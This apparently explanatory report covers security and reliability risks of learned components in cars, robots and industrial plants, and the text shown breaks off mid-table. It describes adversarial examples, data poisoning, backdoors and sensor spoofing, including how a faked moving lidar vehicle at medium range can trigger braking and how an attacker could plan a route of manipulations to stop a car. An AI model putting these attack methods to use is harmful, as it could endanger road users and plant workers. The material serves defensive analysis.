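# Security risks of machine learning in cyber-physical systems

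## Cyber-physical systems, machine learning and the four security properties

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process, usually in a closed loop. Examples include cars that brake by themselves, warehouse robots, power grids, waterworks and chemical plants. Many of these systems take in data from the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning networked sensors, actuators and devices. Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that run industrial plants and infrastructure, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office.

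Many of these systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Learning makes some jobs possible that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. It also changes how the system can fail and what an attacker can do to it. Control systems posed their own security problem well before they had learned components. In 2008 Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry asked in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* how the security of control systems differs from that of other computers, and much of the difference comes from the control loop.

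### The control loop

In a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a sensor such as a radar or camera measures the gap. A computer, the controller, compares the measurement with the desired gap (the set point) and works out a command. Actuators, here the motor and brakes, carry out the command and change the car's speed. The new speed changes the gap, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. NIST, the US standards institute, divides an industrial control loop into the same parts in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, with valves, breakers and motors as the actuators.

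A simple controller for the car fits on one line:

*a = k₁(d − d\*) + k₂(v_ahead − v)*

Here *a* is the commanded acceleration, *d* the measured gap, *d\** the set point, *v* the car's own speed and *v_ahead* the speed of the car in front. The constants *k₁* and *k₂* determine how sharply the car reacts. If the set point is two seconds of travel, it equals 60 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). If both cars drive at this speed but are only 50 metres apart, and *k₁* is 0.1 per second squared, the command is to brake at 1 metre per second squared.

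This kind of feedback corrects for hills, headwinds and worn tyres, even though the formula includes none of them, because their effects show up in the next measurement. But the controller relies entirely on the measured gap. If the sensor overestimates the gap by ten metres, the car settles ten metres too close to the car ahead, even though the controller and brakes work as designed.

Loops can also be nested, so that the result of one serves as the set point of another. NIST puts their cycle times between milliseconds and minutes. In the car, a slow loop might pick the cruising speed while a fast one adjusts the brake pressure.

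### Where machine learning enters

In cars, the most familiar use of machine learning is perception. A radar returns a distance more or less directly, but a camera returns pixels, which a neural network has to turn into "car, 50 metres ahead, same lane". Forecasting models build on perception to predict, for example, whether a driver in the next lane is about to cut in. Grid operators similarly use models to predict tomorrow's demand for electricity. Anomaly detection usually runs beside the loop. A model fitted to normal readings raises an alarm when new readings depart from them, whether because of a worn bearing or tampering. A learned model can also replace the control formula above. Some robots go furthest in this direction, using vision-language-action models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

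A self-driving car runs several such models, and which of them matter depends on what the car is doing. A kerb detector matters when the car is parking, for example, and a lane detector matters on the motorway. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the car as a state machine, with a set of modes (stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking) and rules for moving between them. They then work out how an attacker with only partial influence over each model could best bring the car to a stop. The answer depends on how engineers have set up the whole car. A false obstacle makes a car tuned for caution slow down and eventually stop, while a car tuned to keep moving drives round it. The attacker's best choice during lane keeping can even depend on weaknesses in models that the car uses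 only later, when it decelerates or parks. This is early, mathematical work with no trial on a real vehicle, but it gives a good reason not to judge the security of a system by testing its models one at a time.

Industrial plants have a standard map for questions of this kind. The Purdue model sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels, from the equipment that touches the process up to the office. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, together with agencies from five other countries, placed uses of AI on these levels in joint guidance for plant operators:

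| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical role of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small rugged computers that run one machine or line) | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
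| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the control software behind them | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of process data | Prediction of maintenance needs, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Workflow planning, threat detection, large language models |

Predictive models sit mostly on levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to a written request, sit mostly on levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant. Most of these models are used to advise a person, and only those at level 1 act close to the process. In the distance-keeping car, by contrast, the learned component sits inside the fast loop, and nobody checks its output before the brakes respond. Applying findings about cars to refineries, or the reverse,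 therefore requires some care.

### Reliability, integrity, availability and confidentiality

Three of the four properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, come from information security. For a document on an office server, confidentiality means that only people entitled to read it can do so, integrity means that it is correct and nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it opens when someone needs it. The fourth property, reliability, comes from engineering and is the probability that a system does its job correctly for a stated time under stated conditions.

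The security properties need some restatement when a system controls a physical process. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2025) restates them for control loops that run part of their computation on remote servers. If *y* is a measurement and *u* is a command, an attack on integrity adds something to one of them, so that the controller receives *y + a* instead of *y*, or an actuator such as the brakes receives *u + b* instead of *u*. An attack on availability keeps the measurement or the command from arriving. Confidentiality fails when an outsider can infer the measurements, the commands, the state of the process or the model that links them.

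Integrity is more demanding in cyber-physical systems than in an office. Cryptography can show that a command came from the right sender and that nobody changed it on the way. Ali and colleagues point out that such a command may still be unsafe, because it is out of date, because the controller computed it from corrupted data, or because an attacker has taken over the legitimate sender. Someone may also arrange the scene in front of a car's camera to mislead its neural network, even if the image that reaches the network matches what the camera recorded bit for bit.

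Availability includes meeting a deadline. The system has to sense, transmit the data, compute a command, transmit it back and apply it within one control period. If a correct command arrives a tenth of a second late, a car at motorway speed has already travelled another 3 metres.

Confidentiality covers documents, the learned model, and operating data, which can reveal a production schedule or the hours when people occupy a building.

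A system can be highly available but unreliable, although people often treat the two properties as the same, as NIST does in passing when it glosses high availability as reliability. A distance controller that drops out at random once an hour on average, and recovers after one second, is available 99.97 percent of the time. If the failure rate is constant, its chance of getting through a given hour without dropping out is only about 37 percent (*e*⁻¹). Which figure matters depends on what the car is doing during the outage.

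Security also differs from reliability in the assumptions engineers can make about failures. They commonly make systems reliable by adding redundant parts, assuming that two parts seldom fail at the same time. An attacker can make both fail at once, so NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. With learned components, the assumption is unreliable even without an attack, because two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same image.

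### Security, safety and the plant operator's priorities

Functional safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of physical harm caused by the system malfunctioning. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that handle it. Neither guarantees the other. A car is unsafe if the neural network that processes its camera images overlooks a cyclist, even when there has been no security breach. Copying the network's parameters without permission is a security breach, but it may not immediately endanger anyone.

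Safety and security can also conflict. A strict login procedure protects a control panel, but it can delay an operator who needs to act while the pressure in a vessel is rising. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that brings the process to a safe state once a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer products let the two communicate.

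Plant operators typically put safety first and rank integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, while office IT puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. Many industrial processes run continuously, so even a momentary outage or a reboot may be unacceptable, and a false reading or command can injure people, damage equipment or pollute a river. Operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, test every software change before installing it and keep equipment for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. These practices make machine learning awkward to use, because engineers normally respond to declining accuracy by retraining the model and installing the new version. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide that describes operators' practices.

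Confidentiality may deserve more than its low rank when a plant relies on learned models, because losing it can help an attacker compromise integrity later. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a central store of operating data, which training requires, can help an attacker plan a more targeted disruption of the process. An attacker can also practise on a stolen model.

### What a learned component changes

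Engineers can specify the right output of the one-line distance controller for every gap and speed, and then check the program against that specification. They cannot do this for the camera network, because there is no list of all the pixel patterns that show a car. The training examples take the place of a specification, and testers can only try more examples.

The component's behaviour therefore depends on data as much as on code. Two networks with identical code will behave differently if their makers trained them on data from different roads. Machine learning has two phases. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model computes outputs for new inputs. Some systems learn online, meaning they keep adjusting their parameters during use, so the two phases overlap.

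What training can promise is statistical. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, set out the standard theory. Inputs *x* and correct answers *y* come from an unknown probability distribution *D*. A loss function *l* measures how wrong the model *h* is on each of them, and the quantity of interest is the expected loss

*r(h) = E[l(h(x), y)]*,

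the average over everything *D* can produce. Since nobody knows *D*, training minimises the average loss over a finite sample. Under certain conditions, among them a large enough sample, theory then guarantees that

*P(|r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ*,

where *ĥ* is the model that training found and *h\** the best one in the family of models considered. In words: with high probability (at least 1 − *δ*), the trained model is on average almost as good (within *ε*) as the best available.

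This guarantee has two large gaps. First, it concerns an average, so a model can be badly wrong in rare situations with almost no effect on its score. For example, if a test set of 10,000 images includes five of an overturned lorry, a network that misses only those five scores 99.95 percent. Second, the guarantee assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution *D* as the training data. Engineers call a mismatch between the two distribution shift, and it can arise without an attacker, for example when a plant changes its production process. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to the same kind of mismatch, which an adversary creates on purpose in either the training data or the inputs.

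Learned models are also hard to explain, because a wrong classification results from a great many parameters acting together rather than from a faulty line of code that can be located. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, this makes a plant's errors harder to diagnose, its audits harder and its recovery slower. Operators who cannot tell why a model raised an alarm also have a harder time deciding whether to stop the line.

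### How researchers classify attacks

Papernot and colleagues describe a machine learning system as a four-stage pipeline that collects inputs from sensors or stored data, processes them digitally, feeds them to the model, and passes the model's output to something that acts on it. In their example, a camera films the road, software extracts pixels, a network outputs "stop sign" and the car stops. An attacker can interfere at every stage. A cyber-physical system differs from other systems, such as a spam filter, in the last stage.

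They also applied the three classical security properties to machine learning. Confidentiality concerns the model and its training data. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses, which need not be wrong answers. If an alarm sounds only above a certain confidence threshold, lowering the model's confidence can be enough. They argue that availability has a clear meaning only for the system around a model, not for the model itself. Inputs that make one self-driving car stop suddenly are an attack on the integrity of its model, but they may also block a motorway, which makes them an attack on the availability of the road.

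*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy, is the current reference for vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, the attacker's three basic goals are to break availability, violate integrity and compromise privacy. "Privacy" is the field's usual word for what this report calls confidentiality, and it includes the theft of a model. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions on a model.

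The capabilities are more concrete. An attacker may control some of the training data, the labels on them, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs in use, or may merely be able to send queries and read the answers. The main kinds of attack on predictive models combine these as follows:

| Attack | Stage | Usual access | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with an adversarial example (an input altered so that the model gives a wrong output) | Inference | Control of inputs, sometimes with queries | Integrity |
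| Data poisoning (altered training data that make the trained model misbehave) | Training | Control of some training data | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger) | Training, then inference | Control of some training data and of later inputs | Integrity |
| Model poisoning (altered parameters) | Training or supply chain | Control of the model | Integrity or availability |
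| Energy-latency attack (inputs that make the model slow or power-hungry) | Inference | Queries | Availability |
| Extraction of the model or of facts about its training data | Inference | Queries | Confidentiality |

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's inner workings and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Papernot and colleagues used "white-box" more loosely, for any inside information, so results from different years are not always comparable.

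Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test against the worst case. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because an attacker without inside knowledge can often train a substitute model and use it to develop an adversarial example that also works on the target. A manufacturer that puts a model into a product also gives a copy to every buyer, and some buyers may be able to reverse-engineer it.

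Papernot and colleagues draw another distinction that matters for cyber-physical systems, between changing a model's inputs directly and changing them only through the pipeline. An attacker who has broken into the car's computer can edit individual pixels, but one standing at the roadside can only alter the scene, and the alteration has to survive distance, viewing angle, light and the camera's processing. A high success rate for direct pixel edits may therefore not carry over to roadside attacks.

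The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks on the learned component. Vassilev and colleagues leave break-ins to the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity, and they exclude failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. For a car or a power grid, this second exclusion leaves out much of the danger, since a missed obstacle causes the same collision whether or not anyone intended it. Defenders also lack the kind of proof that underpins much of cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues note that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

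## How a model's error becomes a physical event

A model's wrong output does harm only when something acts on it. In a typical self-driving car, the output of a detection network passes through fusion, tracking, prediction, planning and control before it changes how the car moves. Each stage can shrink an error, pass it on or enlarge it. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore counts a system-level attack as successful only if the model's errors affect later components and cause the whole system to fail.

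*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that 74.6 percent of the works it reviewed evaluated only the component under attack, without testing the effect on the rest of the system. It also cites a case in which fooling a camera detector up to 98 percent of the time was still not enough to affect object tracking.

### From detection to the brakes

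Fusion combines the camera with other sensors, such as radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), so an object that one sensor misses may still show up in another. The simplest form is a weighted average. If the camera has weight *w* and its estimate is off by *e*, the fused estimate is off by only *w* × *e*. This protection disappears when the corrupted sensor has most of the weight. Fusion can also do harm when one sensor's data arrive late. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, delayed the lidar data of a recorded drive by one second, and the fusion network missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead even though the camera images were up to date.

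A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next and estimates each object's position and velocity. Trackers tolerate gaps because detectors sometimes miss objects even without an attack. If an attack hides a stop sign in 70 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in ten consecutive frames is only 2.8 percent.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop sign detectors make a car run the sign. They filmed manipulated stop signs on a real road, recorded how often detectors recognised them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The strongest of five attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time against its detector, yet the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. At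 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector still recognised the sign in 90 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the braking distance, violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

A tracker can also worsen a model's error, because it keeps following a false object between detections and can lose a real one whose label keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded data. The tracker discarded the car's history and began tracking it as a new object, whose history was too short for the next stage to predict its path.

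The prediction stage extends each tracked path a few seconds into the future, and errors grow with time. If the tracker wrongly estimates that a car in the next lane is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second, the car's predicted position will be 3 metres off after three seconds, which may be enough to put it in the wrong lane. Practical software limits this growth. For example, Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, smooths paths before extending them and may skip prediction for objects that barely move.

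Many perception errors do not affect a vehicle's plan. For example, misplacing a car on the far side of the road usually leaves the best manoeuvre unchanged. The planner also revises its plan continually, so a later, correct detection can undo an earlier mistake. But small errors can also have large effects, since a few centimetres can decide whether the planner treats an object as being in the lane and brakes hard. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard detector scores treat all errors equally, so they do not separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones.

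Some newer driving models predict and plan inside one network, so there are no separate stages to inspect. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that replacing such models' wrong internal predictions about surrounding vehicles with correct ones often returned the plans to a safe course and reduced collisions, though the researchers counted collisions in the models' internal representations, not on a road. In near-collisions, the models attended to the critical vehicle too late. They also drove worse when the researchers removed surrounding vehicles, which should have made driving easier. An error about a vehicle that poses no danger may therefore affect the plan.

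Finally, the controller turns the plan into steering and braking commands. Limits on the size of a command and how fast it may change soften sudden errors, and an independent override can block a dangerous command. Simple vehicles have few other safeguards. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested small research vehicles in which one camera fed a neural network and the network fed a proportional controller, without fusion. False lane lines projected onto the track and tampering with the network's output both caused large steering deviations, and neither slowed the computer noticeably. The vehicles drove at only 1 to 2 metres per second and had no special defences, so the results are better evidence about short pipelines than about production cars.

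A fatal crash shows how an error can pass through several stages without any attacker. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, a crash officially investigated in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact and that the system classified her as a vehicle. It then changed its classification several times. According to *Blind Spot*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around what it considered a stationary obstacle, but abandoned the plan when it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course. The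 sensors had detected her in time, but the later stages could not recover the motion information lost in tracking.

### An error inside a closed loop

Any error that survives these stages enters the control loop, where its effect depends heavily on how long it lasts. To make such effects calculable, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models only the statistics of the perception error, not the neural network that produces it. It treats the output of perception as the true state of the world plus this error.

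The same idea works for a car that tries to stay in the middle of its lane. Let *x* be its true distance from the middle in metres and *u* the sideways speed that the controller commands. With ten steps per second, the position follows

*x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t)*.

The camera reports *x + e* instead of *x*, and the controller steers against what it reads:

*u = −2(x + e)*.

Putting the second line into the first gives *x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.2e*. If the car starts in the middle and *e* is a constant 0.5 metres, the following happens:

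| Step | True position (m) | Controller's reading (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| 5 | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 10 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| 20 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The car settles half a metre off, where the controller's reading, *x + e*, is zero. From the readings alone, this looks like a successful correction. A higher gain would only bring the car to the same wrong position sooner, because the position where *x + e* is zero does not depend on the gain. Adding a term that accumulates past deviations does not help either. It can correct for a steady crosswind because the resulting offset appears in the measurement, but it cannot correct for an error in the measurement itself.

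A brief error moves the car far less than a constant one, which the loop passes on in full. If *e* is 0.5 metres for a single step, the car moves 10 centimetres and then loses a fifth of the remaining deviation with every step. If *e* varies randomly around zero, independently from step to step, the car's typical deviation is only a third of the typical error.

A second, independent sensor would expose the bias. If it measures *x* correctly and has the same weight as the camera, the car settles 25 centimetres off instead of 50, and a monitor can detect the half-metre disagreement between the sensors. Errors that build up slowly are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks on satellite navigation often begin with a small position error and let it grow, so that the filter combining the sensors does not reject it.

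### The system error propagation graph

Tracing errors by hand becomes laborious when a car has many sensors and many ways to fail. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and drew a system error propagation graph for each attack. The graph has three kinds of nodes: physical attacks, errors inside the system, and physical consequences such as a collision or hard braking. Each arrow between nodes is labeled with a condition that must hold for the error to spread. An arrow can start from several nodes, for instance when an attack has to fool both camera and lidar.

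The conditions refer to properties of the error. Precision is how accurately the attacker controls the error, continuity is whether it persists from frame to frame, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. Other properties are whether the target is moving, whether the error changes over time and how close to the car it appears. Rules keep the graphs consistent. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90 percent of frames cannot have "high" continuity at first, although a tracker may later raise it to "high" by bridging the gaps. A collision or emergency braking requires an error close to the car.

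An attacker who creates a false vehicle in a car's lidar data poses a more realistic threat by placing it in motion at medium range than by placing it directly in front of the car. Nearby objects produce dense lidar readings, so faking one within 5 metres remains hard against modern sensors and robust detectors. A moving false vehicle at medium range is easier to create. If it persists over several frames, the tracker accepts it as an object, the prediction stage extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes for the predicted conflict. The attack still depends on fusion giving the lidar more weight than the camera, and on the attacker keeping the false vehicle's motion consistent.

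Most of the survey's eight findings on feasibility explain why an attack that fools a model may fail against a car. Fusion is the first obstacle, and only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested against it. Weather, light and incomplete knowledge of the target make attacks less precise. Many attacks must also be sustained, which is difficult. In one earlier experiment, misleading a prediction model over six frames was much harder than misleading it in one. Errors that influence planning only indirectly, such as a misread traffic sign or a delayed detection, cause harm only in certain traffic situations. Simplified test systems can also exaggerate the danger. For example, earlier work had successfully attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings.

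However, tracking and prediction can amplify errors in detection, and errors in localisation spread widely because so many components rely on the car's estimated position. In a trial on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues shifted that estimate by less than a metre. The prediction stage then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although perception and tracking had worked correctly.

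To check the graphs, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 security researchers to each assess the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects of correctness, at least 90 percent rated the graph correct or largely correct, and 87 percent said they would use a similar method in their own work. Only 53 percent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. These ratings are decent evidence that the graphs describe the published attacks faithfully, but they don't test whether the graphs predict what a complete vehicle would do. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they can show where a path breaks but not how often an error gets through. They also assume separate stages and leave out driving models that use one network for the whole task.

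### Steering a system through its states

Choi and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from the state an attacker wants the system to reach. In every mode of the car's state machine, the attacker tries to bring about one particular action. The probability of moving from mode *s* to mode *s′* when the attacker aims for action *a†* is

*T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†) · 1[T(s, a†) = s′] + (1 − α(s, a†)) · Σₐ P(a|s) · 1[T(s, a) = s′]*.

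Here *α(s, a†)* is the probability that the manipulation works, *T(s, a)* is the mode that action *a* leads to, and *1[…]* equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *P(a|s)* is the attacker's estimate of how the car behaves when left alone. The first term covers a successful manipulation, and the second covers a failed one, after which the car behaves as usual and may still end up in *s′*. For example, if the attacker can force the car to slow down with probability 0.5, and it would have slowed down anyway with probability 0.1, the total probability that it slows down is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

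These probabilities make the problem a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. Solving it gives a policy, which is the best action to aim for in each mode. The reward for reaching the target shrinks the longer it takes, so the value of a step includes the value of the position it leads to.

The route with the easiest first step may therefore not be the attacker's best choice. Suppose two routes lead to a stop, and each requires the attacker to force two steps. On the first route, the steps succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the attack works 16 percent of the time. On the second, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, so the attack works 30 percent of the time, although the first step is harder. If the probability for the last step of the first route rose to 0.4, that route would work 32 percent of the time and become the better choice, even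 though neither first step had changed.

The work by Choi and colleagues is still in progress and has no field tests, and its simple version makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole state machine and the success probabilities, and that these probabilities stay the same whatever the camera shows. It also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, whereas a real manipulation might trigger a third action that nobody intended. Failed attempts carry no penalty for the attacker, as if no one could notice them. Choi and colleagues leave open how to defend against such attacks, including whether engineers could redesign the state machine to make these routes harder.

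### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Testing components one by one may not be enough if the effect of an error depends on everything around it. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is not compositional, meaning that parts which are each safe can form an unsafe whole. The paper considers robots and vehicles in which one layer, often a language model, chooses a goal, a second plans a movement and a third controls the motors. Each layer does its own job well. The language model follows the instruction, the planner finds an efficient path and the controller follows that path accurately.

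According to Ma and colleagues, the risk arises where the system's layers meet. A goal such as "move the glass carefully, someone is standing nearby" reaches the controller as a list of positions, without the reason for caution. The controller may then carry out a dangerous plan while staying within every limit on force and speed. The layers also work at different speeds, so a plan can go out of date while the controller is still executing it. A series of individually harmless actions can also add up to a hazard. Ma and colleagues ran no experiments for their survey. Their evidence comes from other groups' benchmarks, in which language models produced plans that were sensible but physically hazardous.

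The lane example shows that the claim is right in one sense. Suppose the camera's specification allows errors of up to 0.5 metres, and the controller's specification requires it to bring the measured deviation to zero. Both parts can meet their specifications while the car drives half a metre off centre. If the lane has only 0.4 metres of room on each side of the car, the car leaves its lane even though neither part has failed.

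The same example also shows how to guarantee a limit for the whole system. If the camera's error never exceeds 0.5 metres and the car starts within 0.5 metres of the middle, its next deviation is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 metres. The deviation stays within that limit at every later step, however the error varies. The calculation works for any bound, so if a lane has 0.4 metres of room, the camera's error must stay below 0.4 metres.

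Engineers call such a statement an assume-guarantee contract. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification tool for systems with learned components, a run of the system satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes combining contracts by verifying each component separately, then checking that each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. It adds that the interfaces between components must preserve the meaning of the data, which is close to Ma and colleagues' point about lost information. The contract also has to cover the age of the data as well as their accuracy. In the lane example, if the measurements reach the controller eight steps late, the camera's measurements stay within their error bound, but the car swings from side to side in ever wider arcs.

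A system's safety can be derived from its components' contracts, but only when those contracts include everything the components need from one another. Learned components make this harder, because nobody can prove a bound on a vision model's error for every possible image. ScenicProver instead uses the probability that a run satisfies the contract. If three components each satisfy their contracts in 99 percent of runs, and the contracts fit together, the whole system is safe in at least 97 percent of runs. This figure holds only under conditions like those tested. A system can also behave safely when one of its components is unreliable, as in Wang and colleagues' simulation, where the car stopped despite an unreliable detector.

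A recent recall gives the claim some support, though not conclusive support. In July 2026 Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covering the driving system in 3,871 vehicles. On 18 May, seven of its cars had driven between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to the report, the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A wrong priority would be the kind of failure Ma and colleagues describe, because avoiding hazards is safe behaviour on its own. Failing to recognise the zone would be an ordinary perception error. It is unclear from the report how much each contributed. Waymo's software update addressed both, and it also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which reduces the danger in either case.

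## Reliability under drift, rare situations and hardware faults

Learned components also fail when nobody attacks them. The world can change after training, a vehicle can meet a situation missing from its training data, and a chip fault can alter a number inside the model. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these problems from security problems by the absence of an attacker. The paper calls a network reliable if its behaviour stays the same despite changes in its surroundings, manufacture or deployment. Probably no network in use meets this standard. Treating reliability as a probability is more useful, but that probability is very hard to estimate for rare, serious failures.

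### Distribution shift and drift

The probability of meeting an input *x* with the correct answer *y* is the product of two factors:

*P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)*.

Either factor can change after training. If *P(x)* changes, the model receives unfamiliar inputs, although the relationship it learned still holds. This happens when a neural network trained on camera images from a desert city is used in fog. If *P(y|x)* changes, the inputs look familiar but the right answers are different, which engineers call concept drift. For example, a model may forecast electricity demand from the weather, but as households install solar panels, demand on the grid on a sunny afternoon falls below what it was in the training years.

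Software can often detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data. Detecting concept drift requires comparing predictions with what actually happened. A grid operator can do this the next day, but a car has no correct labels for the scenes it drives through.

A change to an industrial process can make a model raise false alarms or miss real faults. Suppose an anomaly detector monitors the temperature of a bearing. Healthy readings are normally distributed with a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the alarm goes off above 66 °C. About one healthy reading in 740 then causes a false alarm. If the plant raises its output and the healthy mean climbs to 64 °C, about one healthy reading in six causes a false alarm, and operators will soon start ignoring the detector.

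If the plant cuts its output instead, and the average falls to 56 °C, the detector raises few alarms and seems to work well. But a fault that heats the bearing by 8 °C now triggers the alarm on only 16 percent of readings, down from 84 percent, even though the detector's software has not changed and reports no error.

Retraining on recent data adapts the detector to the new process, but it can also make the detector treat a fault as normal. Suppose the alarm goes off when a reading is 6 °C above the average of the past 30 days. A bearing that warms by 0.02 °C a day stays only about 0.3 °C above that average, so alarms remain rare while it heats from 60 to 80 °C in under three years. A fixed upper limit alongside the learned one would catch this. Someone who can influence the readings could also exploit the retraining, which is a form of poisoning.

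### Situations missing from the training data

Each rare situation matters little on its own, but there are many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual traffic situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. If the training data cover 5 million miles, the chance that a given kind never appears in them is *e*⁻⁰·⁵, or 61 percent. About 607 kinds are therefore missing from the data, and the car meets one of these about every 16,500 miles.

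Nobody knows the true number of kinds of situation, but the data can be used to estimate how often new ones will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance covered. In this example, about 303 kinds appear once in 5 million miles, which again gives a rate of one new kind per 16,500 miles. A team that keeps finding situations it has seen only once should therefore expect more that it has never seen. The estimate depends on how people define a new kind, and it applies only to roads like those in the data.

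More examples help only if the system also responds correctly to what it recognises. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and changed maps to keep the cars away from places and times where faster roads were more likely to flood. This reduces the danger without changing the model, but someone must predict where the floods will be.

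### Bit flips in memory and processors

A trained network is stored as a long list of numbers, and a hardware fault can change one of them. Shafique and colleagues list memory errors, manufacturing differences between chips, and environmental conditions among the causes. For example, cosmic radiation can flip a single bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The effect depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a number in 32 bits: one for the sign *s*, eight for an exponent *E* and 23 for a fraction *f*. The value is

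*(−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷*.

For the number 0.5, *s* and *f* are zero and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, *E* becomes 11111110, or 254. The value is now 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other bits and other number formats give very different results:

| Format | Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
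| 32-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
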